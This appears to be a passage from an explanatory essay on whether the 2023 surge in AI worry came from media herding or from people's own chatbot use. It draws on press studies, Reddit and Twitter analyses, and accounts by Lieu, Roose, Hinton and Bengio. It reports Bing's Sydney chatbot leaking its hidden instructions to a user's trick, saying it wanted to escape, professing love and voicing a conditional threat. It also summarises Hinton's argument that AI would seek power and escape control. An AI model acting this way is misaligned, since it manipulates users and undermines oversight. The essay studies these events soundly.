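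Some of the change in tone supports the herding account. Two people classified sentences about danger by hand, and the share describing a very broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one person's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Such sentences convey little besides alarm, because readers can't check a danger that isn't described. Coverage also referred more often to experts, executives and political leaders. But the study treats the six months after the launch as a single period, so it can't show how much of the change came before the pause letter.

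The Dutch press was calmer. Dubèl and colleagues analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. Coverage rose early in the year and then gradually declined. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell as neutral ones became more common. They scored only sentences that named ChatGPT, so they could have missed warnings about AI in general, including much of the coverage of the extinction statement. If coverage also declined in the United States, constant news would be a weaker explanation for why concern stayed high there.

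### Which dangers the news described

Alarm about extinction was a small part of news coverage. In the United States, CNN and Fox News covered what chatbots might do to education and jobs, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Fox also raised concerns about political bias, and one host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, separated the dangers more carefully. They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces about AI and found 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided up the pieces and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, or a long-term one, meaning a hypothetical or existential threat. They classified 31 as short-term, 11 as long-term and 32 as not about risk. All three groups grew after ChatGPT's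 launch, but the short-term group grew most.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces by themselves and two more with people from industry. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Computer scientists, the largest group of academics in the sample, also wrote none, while a single mathematician wrote four. One piece, which accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter.

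The study covers only 74 pieces from one country, so it can't establish how much the press elsewhere wrote about extinction. Swedish opinion pages contained many reasons to worry about biased or unreliable AI but rather few warnings of catastrophe. A reader who came to fear extinction by trusting those pages was relying on a handful of people, one of whom had written more than a third of the warnings.

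## What users said had worried them

Search and news records can't show why any particular person became worried about AI, but several people described how it had happened to them. Four questions help to judge whether such an account supports the first-hand explanation:

- Does the person describe something a model did in her own hands?
- Was she worried before the prominent public warnings?
- Did she previously hold a different view?
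- Does she also mention other people's arguments or alarm?

The best evidence that people's own use drove the alarm would come from someone who changed her mind because of her own chats, before the warnings, and who doesn't mention anyone else. Her earlier view matters because a person who already fears AI can find confirmation in almost any chat. An account that mentions other people is still useful, since someone can learn from a chatbot and from colleagues in the same month, but it's hard to tell how much the chatbot influenced her.

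### Ted Lieu and ChatGPT

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, published *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) more than three weeks before Roose's column. He had asked ChatGPT for an attention-grabbing opening paragraph on the case for regulating AI. He printed the result, which described autonomous weapons roaming the streets and hackers launching devastating attacks. He was surprised that the program had written a compelling argument so quickly.

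Lieu had used ChatGPT himself and wrote before the prominent warnings, but using it hadn't changed his mind. He noted that the paragraph ChatGPT wrote for him "reflected my views", and he had already introduced a bill in 2022, after more than two years of work, to regulate police use of facial recognition. The paragraph was also alarming because he had asked for an argument of that kind.

Lieu used ChatGPT to illustrate a case he was already making, and most of the harms he went on to list had nothing to do with chatbots. They included a multi-car accident after a Tesla's self-driving feature apparently malfunctioned, social media algorithms that helped to radicalise terrorists, and facial recognition that was less accurate for people with darker skin. The one harm that clearly involved programs like ChatGPT was that teachers and newspaper editors might struggle to tell whether a person had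 written a text. He called harms of this sort "merely disruptive".

In the same month, Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written and that, TIME reported, he didn't need to edit. His office's *Artificial Intelligence* page quotes him in July 2026 as "still freaked out by AI", which he said had advanced much faster than he had thought possible. By then he had also had three more years of news and expert advice, so the remark is weak evidence of how his first chats affected him.

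### Kevin Roose and Bing

Roose's account fits the first-hand explanation much better. When he first tried the new Bing in February 2023, he was so impressed that he announced he was making it his default search engine, according to the Next Big Idea Club. A few days later he talked to its chatbot for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), it said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" (Mollman, 2023), and he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

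Roose had opposite reactions to the same product within days, so what happened in his chats clearly mattered. He had already encountered a chatbot, since he had published a column about ChatGPT on 5 December 2022. If only first encounters frighten people, as Noy and Zhang's results might suggest, the later chats should not have frightened him.

Roose could have heard beforehand that Bing was behaving strangely. According to Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, the journalist Benj Edwards reported on 10 February that a user had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, and on 14 February that it had lost its mind when someone showed it an article about itself. Willison's own post, which quoted the chatbot as promising not to harm a user unless he harmed it first, came out on 15 February, the day before Roose's column. Someone who had read such reports might have gone looking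 for similar behaviour.

But these reports also show that unease about Bing began before Roose wrote about it. Fortune found that Sydney had rattled users months before Microsoft's public launch, so those users couldn't have been copying him or following an open letter.

Roose's experience is a poor guide to how often such chats happened, because people rarely publish transcripts of ordinary ones. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 13 million daily visitors in January 2023 had had a conversation as disturbing as his, journalists would have had 130 a day to report on, even though 99.999% of visitors saw nothing of the kind.

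### A calmer reading of the same transcript

People who knew the technology well could read Roose's conversation without sharing his fear. Sean McGregor discussed it on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, so he was unlikely to assume that AI was safe. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compared the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who accepts whatever a partner suggests and builds on it. If the comparison is right, a person who keeps a sinister conversation going helps create it, and Sydney's declarations are weak evidence that the program wanted anything.

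Roose's fear was still first-hand, but McGregor's reading shows that how frightening people found the transcript depended heavily on how they thought chatbots worked. Chatbots' mistakes were also open to different interpretations. The Ringer (2023) introduced an interview with Roose by listing some embarrassing failures: chatbots didn't know what year it was, recommended books that didn't exist and wrote nonsense on request. A critic could take this list as proof that there was little to fear, but The Ringer's host compared the technology to the discovery of an alien intelligence.

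### Geoffrey Hinton and the joke

Hinton's change of mind was the most widely reported of 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the computer models he was building. He had worried about autonomous weapons and fake news, but had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity.

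In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) asked Hinton what had changed. Hinton said he had been shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He didn't say whether he had typed in the joke himself or seen someone else's example, but the model was not ChatGPT. He also said that Google had long had chatbots it hadn't released, so he had access to evidence that the public lacked.

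The timing suggests that the open letters didn't cause Hinton's alarm. At the beginning of May he told Lazarus he hadn't been able to sleep for months, which would put the start of his worry in early March or before. CBS News asked him in March about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his answer: "It's not inconceivable." He also thought the pause letter's proposal had no chance of success, because China would not stop.

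Hinton reasoned his way from a model that could explain a joke to one that could destroy humanity. Part of his reasoning was that a person who understands quantum mechanics needs years to teach it to someone else, but when one copy of a digital model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* treats this realisation as a second turning point, alongside the joke. In a May talk that Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton also argued that language models held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person, with far fewer connections than a human brain.

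Hinton also worried about control, though he had not seen a model do any of the things he described. He expected people to let AI systems set their own intermediate goals, because this makes them more useful. He thought the systems would soon seek power, since it helps with almost any goal. He also argued from evolution that if several such systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being kind to humans might not help it do so.

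When Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would kill billions of people, Hinton didn't base his number on a chat. He offered what he called a very sloppy version of an idea from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each of them 50%. The joke seems to have convinced Hinton that very capable AI was near, as Clara's astonishing evening seems to have convinced her, but his reasons to fear it came from arguments.

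Hinton also had worried colleagues. He told Lazarus that he talked regularly to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and described him as "quite concerned". Hinton didn't credit Sutskever with changing his mind, but because they regularly discussed the same technology, their opinions weren't independent.

### Yoshua Bengio's winter

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who helped lay the foundations of the technology behind ChatGPT, had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered it, according to TIME. He needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to his new view of how quickly AI could surpass people. If he remembered correctly, his worry began before Roose's column, both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google.

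It also went against his interests. TIME quotes him comparing the experience to learning that you have been building a bomb after thinking you had acted well all your life. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) explains his change of mind. He wrote that for most of his career, AI had seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about how people might misuse it. He called this "wrong and short-sighted", and thought he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

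Bengio was also responding to other people's arguments. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade and had been hearing many arguments from different people. He wrote the piece partly to clarify these arguments for himself, because he would have liked to be convinced that there was no need to worry. ChatGPT seems to have made him take seriously a danger he already knew about.

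The essay also addresses why leading AI researchers disagreed so strongly about existential risk, even though they were generally rational colleagues with similar values. They had all seen what the new models could do and knew far more than ordinary users about how the models worked. If seeing the models were enough to settle the question, these researchers should have agreed more than they did.

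### How far to trust these explanations

Bengio's case shows how an account can change on its way to the public. On 31 May 2023, a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote in August that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else, and that he had been trying to describe a psychological difficulty. By then, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* had repeated the word as something he told the BBC, and added that he was questioning the value of his work.

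People's own accounts can also mislead, because people often misjudge what changed their minds, and a single striking moment is easier to remember and makes a better story than months of conversations with colleagues. Hinton and Bengio both gave their explanations later, when interviewers asked. Lieu's and Roose's accounts are better in this respect because both men wrote them soon after using the chatbot. Lieu printed his prompt and the New York Times published Roose's whole conversation, so readers could compare each man's reaction with what had caused it.

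These accounts became warnings once they were published. After leaving Google, Hinton gave what TIME called a flurry of interviews. Bengio voiced his anxiety publicly a few weeks later, and the two men were the lead signatories of the extinction statement, according to Obsolete. People who read that Hinton was frightened could not try PaLM themselves. They could examine his arguments, but many probably trusted his judgement instead. So a few people's private experience could have started an alarm that most others joined by following them.

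### What ordinary users posted on Reddit

Many users who never gave an interview wrote about ChatGPT online. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT came out. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025, leaving out very short posts and those that drew almost no comments. They used a program to find recurring themes in the posts, then a language model to label each post with the themes it contained.

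| Theme | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Predictions about AI's future | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Login problems | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |
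| Attachment to the chatbot or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) |

In January 2023, before the Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the open letters, posts about societal collapse or existential threats were about as common as posts about trouble logging in. At most 6.4% of posts touched on either existential threats or wider risks to society, and the share could be lower because a post could contain several themes. Not all of these posts expressed worry. A user who posted a ChatGPT story about robots conquering the world could have been placed in the same category as someone deeply worried about AI.

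The low share is fairly good evidence that early chats did not commonly leave people afraid of catastrophe. Dai and colleagues point out that people tend to post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings, so a frightening chat should have been more likely to appear on the forum than an ordinary one. A few obsessive members didn't dominate the forum either, since the typical member in the study posted only once and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters.

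People who post on Reddit are still not typical users. The site's members are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so they are a poor sample of the public, though a better match for ChatGPT's early users, who were mostly men. A frightened user might also have closed the program and never looked for a forum about it.

The study provides less evidence about the spring of 2023. Dai and colleagues looked for lasting changes in each theme around the dates of OpenAI's major releases, but not around those of the open letters. They also left December 2022 out of their trends, although many people first tried ChatGPT that month. One result suggests that talk of danger was more prominent in 2023 than later. When they used the program to sort all posts up to September 2023, they found a distinct theme of controversy, danger or bans, which was missing when they repeated the exercise in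 April 2024.

Longer experience with ChatGPT gave users new kinds of worries. Privacy concerns became more common as people told ChatGPT more about their lives. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share about chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% to 24%. Posts about emotional attachment began to increase in May 2024, after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that many users came to treat as a companion.

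Attachment to chatbots also shows that a rare experience can matter a lot. By OpenAI's count, only about 2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or emotional issues. But Dai and colleagues examined 1,332 complaints from the week after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment. A few frightening chats in early 2023 could likewise have mattered more than their share of posts suggests, especially if the people who had them were influential.

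### What ordinary users tweeted

Tweets allow a rough comparison of the same people before and after they started using the new tools. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* found mostly favourable views in about 3.07 million English tweets that 1.08 million people posted between January 2019 and 26 March 2023. The period ended four days after the pause letter, so few of the tweets could be reactions to it. The researchers removed accounts that looked automated, then used a program to rate how positive or negative each tweet was.

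The researchers searched users' profiles for 30 common occupations and collected older tweets from 100 people in each. They compared what these 3,000 people tweeted about AI in the 60 days before and after their first tweet about a tool such as ChatGPT. More of them tweeted about AI afterwards, but the average tone did not detectably change. The tone became more positive among illustrators, content creators and data scientists, the only occupations where it changed.

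If trying ChatGPT had alarmed many of these people, their later tweets should have sounded gloomier. The comparison is weak, though, because people's first tweets about ChatGPT don't show when they first used it, and some people will have tweeted about it without ever using it. The later tweets were also limited to those with a hashtag such as #AI, which attracted promoters. After ChatGPT's launch, the cryptocurrency terms "memecoins" and "binance" were among the words that most distinguished AI tweets from earlier ones.

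The researchers also compared each occupation's tone with an existing estimate of how strongly AI could affect its work. People in the more exposed occupations were more positive, with a correlation of 0.71, which isn't what one might expect if they feared losing their jobs. Without illustrators, who were far more negative than anyone else, the correlation fell to 0.47, which could plausibly be due to chance with so few occupations. A lawyer might also praise ChatGPT for saving her an afternoon and still worry about her career, as Noy and Zhang's professionals did, and a program that scores tone would count her as positive.

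People also posted screenshots of their chats, from which the researchers extracted 93,623 prompts. The largest groups included requests for rap lyrics, translations, games and poems. Tweets about using ChatGPT for work or play were mostly positive. Of the ten largest topics, the two with the least favourable tweets were Covid-19 vaccines and AI models themselves, including questions about whether ChatGPT understood what it was saying. This is weak evidence that people who questioned a chatbot about its own nature, as Roose did, came away less happy than people who asked it for a poem. But the AI models group had only 408 prompts, less than half a percent of the total.
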